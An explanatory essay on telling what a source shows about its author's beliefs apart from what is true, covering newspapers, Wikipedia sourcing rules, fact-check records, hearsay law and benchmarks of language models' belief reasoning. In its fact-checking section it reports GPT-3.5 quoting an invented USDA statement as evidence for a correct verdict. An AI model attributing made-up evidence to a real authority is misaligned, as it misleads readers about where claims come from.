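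A newspaper can also match public opinion without having shaped it. PolitiFact notes that New Yorkers were the main readers of the *Journal* and of Joseph Pulitzer's *World*, the other leading yellow paper, which makes it hard to believe that the two papers persuaded the whole country. A scholar whom PolitiFact interviewed thought that Americans already leaned towards intervention, and that the coverage of the *Maine* had little to do with it. News of mass deaths among Cuban civilians had reached them through many papers. If he is right, the *Journal* was a good guide to whether Americans wanted to intervene in Cuba, even though it was not the reason they wanted to. It might still have been a bad guide to whether they were in a frenzy over the ship.

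### Do newspapers follow their readers?

Lucy Maynard Salmon, an American historian who published two long books on newspapers in 1923, thought historians could learn a lot from unreliable ones. Jerry Knudson, writing for the American Historical Association (1993), quotes her view that the spirit of a time is revealed "both by the true and by the false accounts" in its papers. She thought newspapers were evidence of more than opinion. In a passage that Hansen and Paul (2015) reprint in *Editors' comments*, she wrote that a newspaper's chief function was "to record all contemporaneous human interests, activities, and conditions". Knudson credits her as the first to see the value of advertisements for social history. Advertisements have one advantage over news stories as evidence about readers, because a shopkeeper who misjudges what people want to buy loses his own money.

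Knudson goes further than Salmon. He holds that it doesn't matter to the historian of opinion whether news was false, so long as readers believed it and acted on it. That is true, but a newspaper alone can't show that they did. Knudson accepts this and recommends looking for letters, diaries and memoirs. He also argues that newspapers must appeal to the public because otherwise they would go out of business.

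Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) tested something close to that argument in *What Drives Media Slant?*. To measure slant without relying on anyone's impression of a newspaper, they picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in 2005 congressional speeches. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted these phrases in the 2005 news coverage of 433 American dailies, which made up 74% of the country's daily circulation. Each newspaper's score is roughly how Republican they would expect a member of Congress to be if that member used the phrases as the newspaper did.

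Newspapers in more Republican places sounded more Republican. The local vote in the 2004 presidential election explained nearly 20% of the variation in slant. Differences between owners explained about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner resembled each other, but most of the resemblance disappeared once Gentzkow and Shapiro accounted for owners' tendency to buy papers in similar places.

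Newspapers might have been changing their readers' politics rather than responding to them. To check, the researchers used local churchgoing from 1972 to 1998, which predicts how a place votes but which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect. The estimated influence of readers on slant stayed about the same, though it became less precise. The researchers also found a commercial motive for matching readers' politics. Within a metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in the more Republican postal districts. They estimated that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its circulation if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant.

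The 20% figure may understate readers' influence because the measure of slant is very noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, whose politics they could observe independently, noise made up about 63% of the variation. If the same is true of newspapers, readers' politics would explain about half of the real differences in slant. The method can also fail completely. They had to drop the *Chicago Defender* because it printed "African American" so often, and in Congress that phrase strongly predicts a liberal speaker.

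This is good evidence that American dailies in 2005 substantially followed their readers. The table's invented figures for readers' opinion, 0.80 and 0.30, imply a link of similar strength, with opinion explaining about a quarter of the variation in whether papers print such a story. So moving from 50% to 73% isn't absurd for a paper of that kind.

I would be wrong to carry the result straight back to the *Journal*, though, for two reasons.

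Few of the 2005 papers had a rival in the same city, so each had to appeal to most of its town. Hearst competed with several other New York dailies and could do well by pleasing only those who liked his kind of paper. Readers in 2005 also had long-standing party loyalties that an editor could learn from sales, but on 17 February 1898 hardly anyone had yet formed a settled opinion about the *Maine*. At best, the *Journal*'s accusation reflects what its readers already felt about Spain.

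The finding about owners doesn't rule out interference at the *Courier* either, the invented mill-town paper whose owner held shares in the mill. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured party slant across a whole year's news. An owner could leave his paper's party slant alone and still interfere with the one story that affected his investment.

### When somebody else pays, or censors

Newspapers follow their readers' opinions partly because they depend on sales, but some papers don't need the money. Knudson describes how Bolivia's three great tin magnates owned or controlled the three leading newspapers in La Paz. He criticises the historian Herbert Klein for relying on those papers for facts without telling readers who was behind them. In Chile in the early 1970s, the CIA spent $4.3 million supporting conservative newspapers that opposed the elected government of Salvador Allende.

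A newspaper with outside funding can keep publishing even if it annoys its readers. As the subsidy grows, the paper's content becomes weaker evidence of what readers thought (the likelihood ratio falls towards 1) and better evidence of what its funder wanted people to believe. Historians need to know about the money to make that adjustment, which is why Klein's omission matters.

Censorship can cut the link with readers altogether. The historian Allan Nevins (1959) recalled that the Fascists thought of newspapers as "lecture rooms for daily teaching" and therefore kept tight control of them. A lecturer of that sort gives the same lesson whether or not the class believes it. (Language models that developers train only on old print inherit this gap between what papers printed and what people thought.)

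Ian Kershaw needed evidence other than newspapers for *Popular Opinion and Political Dissent in the Third Reich* (1983), his study of Bavaria under the Nazis. He relied on reports about the public mood that police, local administrators and other officials wrote for their superiors, and he found them in more than two dozen Bavarian archives. Rulers who fill the newspapers with praise of themselves can't learn from them whether people are content, so they have a practical reason to ask their officials for more accurate reports.

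The secret police wrote in a strikingly different tone. Peukert (1989) quotes the Düsseldorf Gestapo reporting in 1935, when food was short and prices were rising, that people were discussing the situation daily in "critical, disparaging or malicious" terms at work, in shops and on trams. Peukert describes such reports as "free of all propagandist gloss".

The Nazi regime's own reports on public opinion were biased too. A local official who reported discontent might look as if he had lost control of his district, while a policeman might exaggerate it to show that he was needed. Frightened people also hide their opinions from anyone who could be an informer. It helps to compare these reports with others written by people who had different interests. The exiled leaders of the banned Social Democratic Party, known as SOPADE, collected reports from underground supporters, which tended to stress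 discontent and resistance. In autumn 1939 they reported that Germans had little enthusiasm for war (SOPADE, 1939). Exiles could be expected to write this, but it is more convincing because Kershaw, working mainly from the regime's files, found that Bavarian farmers were dismayed at a war they did not understand.

Kershaw concluded overall that a deeply divided society lay "beneath the surface unity of the propaganda image". In a largely admiring review, *How Popular was the Third Reich?*, Kater accepts this but doubts that Bavaria can represent all of Germany. The Nazi movement began there, but support for the dictatorship was later weaker than in other regions. He suggests that a few small samples from northern or central Germany would have settled the matter better.

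Kater also wonders who was left to support the Nazis if so many people were disillusioned. Grumbling about the price of fat is good evidence that people resented the price, but someone could resent it and still admire Hitler. Kershaw himself showed that many Bavarians were both pious Christians and convinced Nazis, although earlier historians tended to treat strong faith as a sign of opposition. Kater's figures on party membership suggest that workers became more loyal when the war began, though people in a dictatorship may also join the ruling party to protect their jobs.

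## What rules do encyclopaedia editors, fact-checkers and courts follow?

Wikipedia's volunteers, fact-checkers and trial judges work from written rules because they have to decide quickly what a source can show, often in front of people who want a different answer. Historians have more time, and can spend years working out what a police report shows about the mood in Bavaria.

### How Wikipedia's editors use biased sources

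Wikipedia requires its articles to be neutral, but not their sources. Editors should judge a source against the particular statement it is meant to support. Wikipedia's list *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* sums up past arguments about newspapers and websites, and warns that "context matters tremendously". For example, editors accept Al Arabiya, a Saudi state-owned news channel, on subjects unrelated to the Saudi government. They consider it biased on Saudi politics, where the list recommends attributing its claims.

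An editor writing about the invented mill strike of 1919 can attribute the accusation against foreign agitators to the *Courier* but shouldn't state it as fact.

Wikipedia editors usually treat a newspaper report from the time as a primary source, and may cite it only for plain descriptions that any educated reader could check against the report. So the editor can't add that the owner was using his paper to discredit the strikers, however obvious that seems, until a historian or another secondary source has published that interpretation. A historian could not work under this rule, because interpreting primary sources is most of the job. The rule makes sense for Wikipedia because most editors are anonymous, and readers can't tell which of them interpret well.

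Another rule lets editors cite an otherwise unreliable source for facts about itself, provided that the material isn't unduly self-serving, makes no claims about other people and is clearly authentic. An editor could cite the *Courier* for the year it began printing, but not for the claim that it was the most trusted paper in the county. Citing it for the date uses it as testimony, because the editor takes the paper's word for something its staff would know. She would be using it as a trace if she reported only that it blamed agitators, since she wouldn't have to take its word for anything.

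She also has to attribute the claim to the right party. Wikipedia's essay *Who to attribute in-text*, which is advice rather than policy, bases the choice on who is responsible for the content. She would therefore attribute an unsigned article in the *Courier* to the newspaper, but a letter to the editor to the reader who wrote it, since newspapers print letters that their editors disagree with.

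Even a correctly attributed opinion may not belong in an encyclopaedia article. In *Archive 298* of Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, an editor complains that when a source is listed as usable for attributed opinions, others quote its political commentators on subjects in which the commentators have no obvious expertise. Naming the commentator makes such a sentence true but doesn't give anyone a reason to read it.

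### The decision against the *Daily Mail*

In January 2017 editors of the English Wikipedia opened a formal discussion of the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. They had been arguing about the paper since at least early 2015, according to a statement in The Signpost (2017) from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The editors concluded that the *Mail* was "generally unreliable" and prohibited most citations of it. They objected to its reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication (eTeknix, *Wikipedia Bans Daily Mail as "Unreliable" Citation Source*).

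Langlois and Seignobos would have disliked a verdict on a whole newspaper, since they wanted historians to test one statement at a time. Some Wikipedia editors objected similarly that the *Mail* was reliable on certain subjects. Others replied that when the *Mail* is right, a better source has probably reported the same thing, so Wikipedia loses little by refusing to cite it.

That argument works well for testimony but not for traces. In October 1924, four days before a general election, the *Mail* printed a letter in which a Soviet leader supposedly urged British communists towards revolution. Historians now generally consider the letter a forgery, but no other newspaper is a better record of what the *Mail* told its readers that morning.

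The first paragraph of the decision, which The Wikipedian quotes in *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, makes no allowance for this. It rules out the *Mail* as a source in articles and asks for an edit filter, a program that warns anyone who tries to cite it. But further down, the editors who closed the discussion accepted that citing the *Mail* as a primary source could make sense when the paper itself is the subject, and that it may have been more reliable in the past. They expected such cases to be rare and left them to common sense.

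The filter detects links to the *Mail*'s website but can't apply common sense, so it gives the same warning to an editor citing the *Mail* as evidence of a celebrity's divorce as to one quoting a *Mail* editorial in an article about the *Mail*. A warning is probably the right response, because the editor quoting the editorial can ignore it.

Editors and journalists have disagreed about what Wikipedia's 2017 decision on the *Daily Mail* means. The Outline argued in *Wikipedia's method for sorting out "good" and "bad" sources is a mess* that Wikipedia never truly banned the paper. In *Archive 280* of Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, an editor counts 37 discussions of the *Mail* and points out that the decision never uses the word "deprecate", Wikipedia's term for strongly discouraging a source. The editor still thinks the decision describes almost exactly that.

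### Did she say it, and is it true?

When a candidate is quoted as saying on television that crime has doubled, a recording will settle whether she said it, but a fact-checker also needs police figures or surveys to find out whether crime has doubled. If somebody on social media invented the quotation, then "the candidate said that crime has doubled" is false even if crime did double.

Many fact-checkers publish their findings in a format called ClaimReview, which lets software read them. According to schema.org's *claimReviewed*, between 1,000 and 10,000 web domains used the format's field for the claim as of August 2026. schemaorg-kit's *Claim Review (Fact Check) Rich Results*, a guide to a software library, includes an invented record with these entries:

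- *Claim:* "Vaccines cause autism in children."
- *Author of the claim:* Social Media User
- *Verdict:* False
- *Author of the review:* Health Facts Initiative

The record has two fields called "author". The one inside the description of the claim names the claimant, and the one outside it names the fact-checker. A program that paired the claim with the outer author could report that the Health Facts Initiative believes vaccines cause autism, when it had in fact debunked that claim.

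The same thing can happen without the special format. In the example in Google's *Fact check* documentation, a page debunks the claim that the world is flat, and the page's title is simply "The world is flat". Anyone who copied only the title and the name of the website would get the publisher's opinion backwards. (AI search tools can make a similar error when they take a passage from a page that describes a false belief.)

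The maintainers of the standard later created a separate record for claims. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), on schema.org's blog, describes a claim as a statement that an author makes and that appears in one or more places. Recording the author separately from the places can show that one organisation keeps repeating a claim, or that many websites have copied it from one person. This helps historians avoid counting ten copies of one accusation as ten witnesses.

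A ClaimReview record has only one verdict, on the claim itself, so the verdict can be right even if the record names the wrong claimant. The fact-checker vouches for the claimant's name just by entering it.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. It records who made each claim, who published it and when. Annotators also labelled each claim by type. Quote verification covers whether somebody said certain words, and position statements cover whether a public figure supports or opposes something. Other types cover events, numbers and causes.

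These types correspond quite well to the different claims someone might base on the *Courier* article. "The *Courier* blamed agitators" calls for quote verification, "the *Courier*'s owner opposed the strike" is a position statement, and "agitators brought the men out" is a causal claim. The types are useful because a verdict of "supported" is ambiguous on its own. For a quotation, it means only that the person said the words. Someone who removes "the *Courier* said that" from a claim while tidying it up has changed its type, and the new claim may need a different verdict.

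Checkers sometimes need to know the claimant's reasons before they can test a claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks". The claimant meant that manufacturers need a chemical from sharks, so searching for sharks that died of vaccination would be useless. The checker has to treat the claim as evidence of the claimant's reasoning before testing whether it is true.

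The researchers let annotators cite unreliable websites, because showing that a claim began on an untrustworthy site is an ordinary part of fact-checking. They compiled a list of known sources of misinformation and flagged those sites in the annotators' search results. In the dataset, 85 answers relied on a flagged site.

They also tried the dataset on GPT-3.5, a very old OpenAI model. It correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens to be true, but the US Department of Agriculture statement it quoted as evidence was invented. A test that scored only verdicts would count this answer as a success despite the false attribution. Current models are far more capable and can usually search, so this example doesn't show how often they make the same mistake.

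### One remark under two hearsay rules

American federal courts have the most explicit version of the distinction. Under Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which U.S. Courts publishes, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine an absent speaker. (The definition is precise enough that researchers have used it to test language models.)

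Suppose a warehouse at the mill burns down. A foreman tells his neighbour, "I'm afraid of Hale. He burned the warehouse." The foreman then leaves town and can't be found, but the neighbour is willing to testify. Lawyers can question her closely about whether the foreman said this, but not usefully about whether Hale did it, because she knows nothing about the fire.

Whether the jury may hear the remark depends on what a party wants it to prove:

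| What the party wants to prove | Rule 801(c) | Rule 803(3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale burned the warehouse | Hearsay | No help, because this is a belief offered to prove the fact believed | Out, unless another exception fits |
| The foreman was afraid of Hale | Hearsay, because the party relies on "I'm afraid" being true | Covers it, as a statement of present emotion | In, if his fear matters to the case |
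| The foreman accused Hale, who is suing him for slander | Not hearsay | Not needed | In |

Rule 803(3) makes a hearsay exception for statements about the speaker's state of mind at the time, including emotions, motives, intentions and plans. The legal line differs slightly from the line between testimony and trace. If we use the foreman's "I'm afraid" to prove that he was afraid, we take his word for what he felt, so the statement is testimony about his own mind. The rule admits it anyway, much as Wikipedia lets editors cite an unreliable source for information about itself.

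Rule 803(3) lets a jury use a person's statement as evidence of what they believed, but not as evidence that the belief was true, unless the statement concerns the speaker's own last will. Without that limit, the hearsay rule would exclude almost nothing. Anyone who sincerely says that Hale burned the warehouse also reveals that they believe it, so a lawyer could offer every accusation as evidence of belief and then ask the jury to infer from the belief that Hale set the fire.

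Rule 803(16) makes a hearsay exception for statements in authentic documents prepared before 1998, so a genuine *Courier* article from 1919 could be admitted as evidence that agitators caused the strike. If the writer was only repeating what the mill's manager had told him, Rule 805 would require a separate exception for the manager's statement. Admitting the article would only let the jury hear the accusation, and the jurors could still decide that it was worthless.

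### "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me"

The foreman's remark has two sentences, so a judge could let the neighbour repeat only the first. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court considered a statement that nobody could divide.

Zenana Shepard, the wife of an army doctor at Fort Riley in Kansas, collapsed in May 1929. Two days later she asked her nurse to fetch a bottle of whisky from her husband's closet. She said she had drunk from it just before collapsing and that it had smelled and tasted strange. She asked whether enough was left to test for poison, then said, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me." She died in June. Her husband was in love with another woman, and a jury convicted him of murder.

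At trial the prosecution offered the accusation for its truth, as a dying declaration, an exception courts make for statements by people who know they are about to die. But Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Court, found that the woman who made it had still hoped to live. Her mind had cleared, her doctors weren't yet alarmed, and two weeks later she asked one of them, "You will get me well, won't you?"

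The appeals court had upheld the conviction on different grounds. Defence witnesses had described Mrs Shepard as tired of life, which suggested suicide. The appeals court reasoned that her accusation could show she had not been suicidal, whether or not her husband had poisoned her. It tried to justify admitting the accusation, which was bad testimony, by treating it as a trace of her state of mind.

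Cardozo rejected this because nobody at the trial had offered the accusation for that purpose. The prosecution had offered it as proof of murder, and the jury had certainly taken it that way. It would be unfair to convict a man with evidence used for one purpose and then defend the conviction as though the evidence had been used for another.

He also thought the new purpose would have failed even if the prosecution had announced it from the start. Jurors would have had to accept the words as a sign that she wanted to live and ignore them as an accusation. He called this "a feat beyond the compass of ordinary minds". The Court reversed the conviction and sent the case back.

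Cardozo wrote that evidence must be excluded when the risk of confusion outweighs its value. He did not claim that people can never keep the two uses apart. The wife's accusation was weak evidence that she wanted to live, since a suicidal person might also blame her husband, and it was very damaging to the defendant. Her question to the doctor was much better evidence that she wanted to recover, and it didn't implicate anyone.

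### Can jurors follow an instruction?

Judges more often admit such evidence and tell the jury how to use it. Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) distinguishes instructions to disregard evidence entirely from limiting instructions, which permit one inference from it and forbid another. Separating a source's testimony from its value as historical evidence requires a limiting instruction.

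American courts sometimes let jurors consider a defendant's criminal record when deciding whether to believe him, but not as evidence that he committed the crime he is on trial for. Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tested whether mock jurors follow this rule by varying the defendant's record across two cases. The record made no difference to how credible the jurors found him, but it did affect how often they convicted him, and they convicted most often when his earlier conviction was for the same crime. So they seem to have used the record only for the forbidden purpose. However, they rated the defendant the least credible witness whatever his record, so his credibility had little room to fall.

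The largest body of research concerns instructions to disregard evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Ignoring evidence is somewhat different from using it for only one purpose, but the legal treatise *Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions* describes the research on limited-purpose instructions as similarly discouraging.

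*Evidence Based Hearsay* (2023), however, presents three replication studies and concludes that jurors evaluate hearsay competently. In *Expert Evidence and Hearsay*, psychology students judged the case of a woman who had killed her abusive husband. They gave less weight to events they heard about only through an expert than to events that independent evidence established.

The students didn't ignore the hearsay. It affected their verdicts mainly by changing how likely they thought the events were, so they were still using it as testimony, only more cautiously. Discounting weak testimony is a skill, but Cardozo doubted a different one. A juror could sensibly give Mrs Shepard's accusation half the weight of sworn evidence and still be using it as testimony, which the Court wanted to prevent.

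Better instructions probably help. Sklansky concludes that they work better when the judge explains the reason for them and gives them at the end of the trial, and when jurors deliberate before returning a verdict. In two studies reported in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2025), a package of several interventions lowered mock jurors' conviction rates. This is promising for instructions to disregard evidence. A test of limiting instructions would also need to check that jurors still used the evidence for its permitted purpose, because a package that made them warier of all evidence could lower convictions too.

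American rule-makers recently removed the need for one such instruction. When a witness contradicts an earlier statement, lawyers can use that statement to attack her credibility. Under the old Rule 801(d)(1)(A), jurors could also treat it as proof of what she had said only if she had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended, by 8 votes to 1, that jurors be allowed to treat any earlier inconsistent statement they may hear for credibility as proof too. It described avoiding a confusing jury instruction as a major advantage. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the change in April, and it takes effect on 1 December 2026. Rules 801(c) and 803(3) did not change.

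Most of the public comments were favourable. One law firm opposed the change because it feared deepfakes, but agreed that most jurors can't follow even the clearest instruction to separate the two uses. The law professor Colin Miller objected that a court could convict someone solely on a statement that the witness no longer stands by.

The committee answered the general worry about hearsay well by pointing out that the witness is in court and lawyers can question her about both versions. But nobody could question Mrs Shepard or the *Courier*'s writer. For sources like these, merging the two uses would remove the confusion by treating every trace as testimony.

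### What each rule requires people to state

A Wikipedia editor who uses the *Courier*'s accusation has to attribute it to the *Courier* in the sentence itself. A fact-checker who publishes a ClaimReview record has to use separate fields for who made the accusation, what it was and whether it is true. A lawyer facing a hearsay objection has to state what she wants the accusation to prove.

Of the three, only the lawyer has to state the inference she is drawing from a source. Attribution identifies only who made a claim. A ClaimReview verdict adds whether the claim is true, but a record that marks an accusation "false" doesn't explain why the article containing it might still be worth reading. None of these rules requires people who use a source to say how strong the evidence is for their chosen purpose.

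The timing of a stated purpose also matters. The prosecution in *Shepard* used the accusation to prove murder, and nobody defended it as evidence of a state of mind until the appeal. Writers do the same when they tell readers that agitators caused the strike, cite the *Courier*, and explain after a complaint that they were only reporting the paper's view.

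## Can models keep what someone believes apart from what is true?

A writer who reports that the *Courier* blamed foreign agitators has to keep that statement separate from her own view of what caused the strike. A language model has to do the same to use a source as a trace. The simplest version of this skill is **belief confirmation**, which means correctly reporting that someone holds a stated belief, even when it is false.

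Belief confirmation is only a small part of using a source as a trace. In the usual test, a person states her belief and the model only has to repeat it. The *Courier*'s writer never said "I believe this", and he may not have believed what he wrote. A model could pass every such test and still conclude from his one article that the whole town blamed foreigners. But a model that fails these tests will probably do no better when it has to infer a belief.

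### The KaBLE benchmark

The best-known test is KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), which a group at Stanford University built. *Belief in the Machine*, by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, describes its 13,000 questions, which are divided into 13 tasks and split evenly between true and false statements. Some tasks only check whether a model knows the facts. In the main belief task, a user writes "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asks whether she herself believes it. The model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. Other tasks give the belief to "James" or "Mary", and sometimes add that the other person doesn't share it.

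In the group's first results, from 2024, models confirmed that the user held a belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief belonged to another person, named James or Mary, they confirmed it was held 80.7% of the time.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All of these are now old. A press summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and for GPT-4o and later models:

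| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in confirming "I believe that…" when the belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in accuracy on "Mary believes that…" when the belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at recognising false statements, but hardly better at confirming that the user believed one. The problem had almost disappeared when the belief belonged to a third person, Mary. This result matters more to anyone working with sources, because historians nearly always ask about a third person. The article's title, which says that language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from fact, is therefore too pessimistic about how the newer models handled other people's beliefs.

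One likely reason models find "I" so much harder than "Mary" is that the first-person question is strange. People who have just stated a belief don't need to ask whether they hold it, so a model may think they are asking whether the belief is true. Developers also train assistants to correct their users' mistakes, which may lead a model to correct a user's belief where it would simply report Mary's.

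The strange question can't be the whole explanation, though. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains. He then asks, "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?" This is a perfectly sensible question with an easy answer. According to Zou, ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. (This is an illustration from an interview, so it is no guide to how often the failure happens.)

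### Eighteen ways to state a belief

KaBLE used only the verb "believe". In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tried 18 expressions with the 1,000 statements from KaBLE's first-person task, including "I suppose", "I am certain", "I was told" and "I seriously doubt". They tested ten models from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download their internal numbers.

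They measured how much more often a model answered correctly when the underlying claim was true than when it was false. Averaged over the ten models, this gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was minus 14, so models confirmed doubts about false claims more often than doubts about true ones.

The figure for "vaguely remember" probably exaggerates the problem. In ordinary English, you can't remember that something happened if it didn't, so a model can reasonably answer "no" when a user asks whether she vaguely remembers a falsehood. This reasoning doesn't apply to "I was told" or "I read online", which Nguyen and Salim put in the same family of expressions, because people often hear and read false things. The family as a whole still showed a strongly positive gap, which is worrying because "I read online that"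 is about the closest the study comes to a report of what a source contained.

The user's stated confidence mattered only at the very top of the scale. When she said she was between 0% and 80% confident, the five largest models were at least 73% accurate on both true and false claims. When she said she was 100% confident, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points on false claims but barely changed on true ones.

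The averages also hide big differences between models. With "believe", Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93% of false beliefs and Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97%. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model confirmed only 33%, while the 27-billion-parameter one confirmed 85%. Larger models usually did better, but not always.

### Answering a different question

Nguyen and Salim think the models can confirm that a user holds a false belief but answer the wrong question. When the user asks whether she believes something, the model works out whether it is true, which they call task confusion. In one example, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, so it answered that she did not suppose it.

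To see how common this was, the researchers had another language model sort 9,000 of the written explanations by type. They checked 200 by hand and agreed with its label 82.5% of the time. About 43% of the explanations were fact-checks of the claim. When the claim was false, those explanations led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

This comparison can't establish that fact-checking causes the errors, since some prompts may both invite fact-checking and be hard to answer. So Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions. Before the change, average accuracy on false claims with the four positive expressions ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain") was 48.3%. It fell to 37.2% when the instructions required fact-checking, and rose to 80.7% when they forbade it and reminded the model to answer the question about the user's belief. The instructions that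 forbade fact-checking also raised accuracy on true claims, from 86.2% to 94.5%.

The results for "seriously doubt" are some of the best evidence for the diagnosis. A model that is really judging whether the user is right would say "no" when she doubts something true, and accuracy was lowest in these cases, at 54.4%. Forbidding fact-checking raised it to 78.1% and nearly closed the gap.

The instruction experiment has two weaknesses. First, the wording that forbade fact-checking also clarified the question, and clarity alone seems to help. An instruction that permitted fact-checking but mentioned "the user's stated belief" raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 56.8%. Second, the right answer is always yes, so anything that makes a model more inclined to say yes will look like an improvement. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, which rules out a preference for option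 (A) but not for agreeing. They suggest mixing in questions such as whether a user who believes something does *not* believe it, which would help to show whether models are just agreeing.

They controlled for agreeableness better in an experiment on the models' internal workings. As a model writes each piece of its answer, it gives different weights to the earlier pieces of text, and engineers call this weighting attention. In all ten models, more attention fell on a false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The researchers then turned this attention down. A model computes a score $s_j$ for each earlier piece of text $j$, and turns the scores into weights:

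$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Subtracting 2 from the scores of the pieces that make up the claim multiplies their weights by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, relative to everything else. The model can still use the claim, but draws on it much less directly while answering.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised confirmation of false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the model was asked whether the same claims were true, where yes would be the wrong answer, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't simply become more likely to agree. But the method worked in only that model. In eight others, overall confirmation changed by about a point or less, and the smallest Llama got worse at both tasks. This is decent evidence that attention to the claim causes some of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B, but weak evidence about the other models.

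A general ban on fact-checking would be a poor policy for anyone who works with sources, because a reader, like Collingwood's constable, often has to know that a statement is false before asking why somebody made it. A good answer to the user with the muddled crusade would acknowledge that she holds the belief and tell her that it is mistaken. Nguyen and Salim likewise want methods that preserve the ability both to recognize a belief and to correct it, and they warn that people could use their instruction to suppress corrections that users need.

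### Saying a sentence without vouching for it

A newspaper prints many sentences that its staff don't vouch for, such as readers' letters. To handle these, a model has to notice what a speaker is doing with her words as well as what they mean. In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without people knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents you as believing that it is.

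The researchers tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, along with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small proprietary model from Anthropic. They wrote 200 sentences like Moore's and asked the models whether "Robin", who had sincerely said them, made sense. Overall, the models judged the sentences much as people do, as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than flat contradictions. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

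In the next version, a teacher asks Robin to read aloud the line on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and to add a comment of her own. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is now reasonable, because she is only reading the first half. The models accepted the sentence more often in this setting, by an average of 53 points when they wrote out their reasoning first and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So most of the models could distinguish a sentence Robin read out from one she asserted.

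They did worse at inferring a speaker's state of mind from her words. Zheng and colleagues used a standard model of how a listener should do this:

$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{words}) \propto P(\text{state})\times P(\text{words}\mid\text{state})$$

This is the same kind of reasoning as with the *New York Journal* and its editor's hostility to Spain. For a model to reason this way, its guesses about who might have said something should be consistent with its predictions of what such people would say.

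The models' predictions of what a person would say often didn't match their answers about who might say it. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and ruled out her saying "it's safe, but I don't believe it". But when asked who might say that sentence, the same models included someone in exactly her position. With written reasoning, models answered that someone might say the sentence in 27% to 58% of the situations where they had predicted nobody would, depending on the model family. Without written reasoning, they did so in 2% to 34%.

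Some of this mismatch may be defensible. The researchers reduced each rating to possible or impossible, and even the situation that best explains a strange remark may rarely produce it. But they found that models often recalled a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin was thinking. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, though Zheng and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A rule learned from philosophy papers may not help models much with an unfamiliar newspaper.

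### Statements offered for something other than their truth

KaBLE's belief-confirmation questions ask only whether someone holds a stated belief. Hearsay questions come closer to the choice between testimony and trace, because whether a remark counts as hearsay depends on what a party wants to prove with it. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, includes a hearsay task with 94 test items. Each item gives a disputed issue and a piece of evidence, and the model has to decide whether the evidence is hearsay. The task leaves out the exceptions to the hearsay rule, such as that for statements about the speaker's own state of mind.

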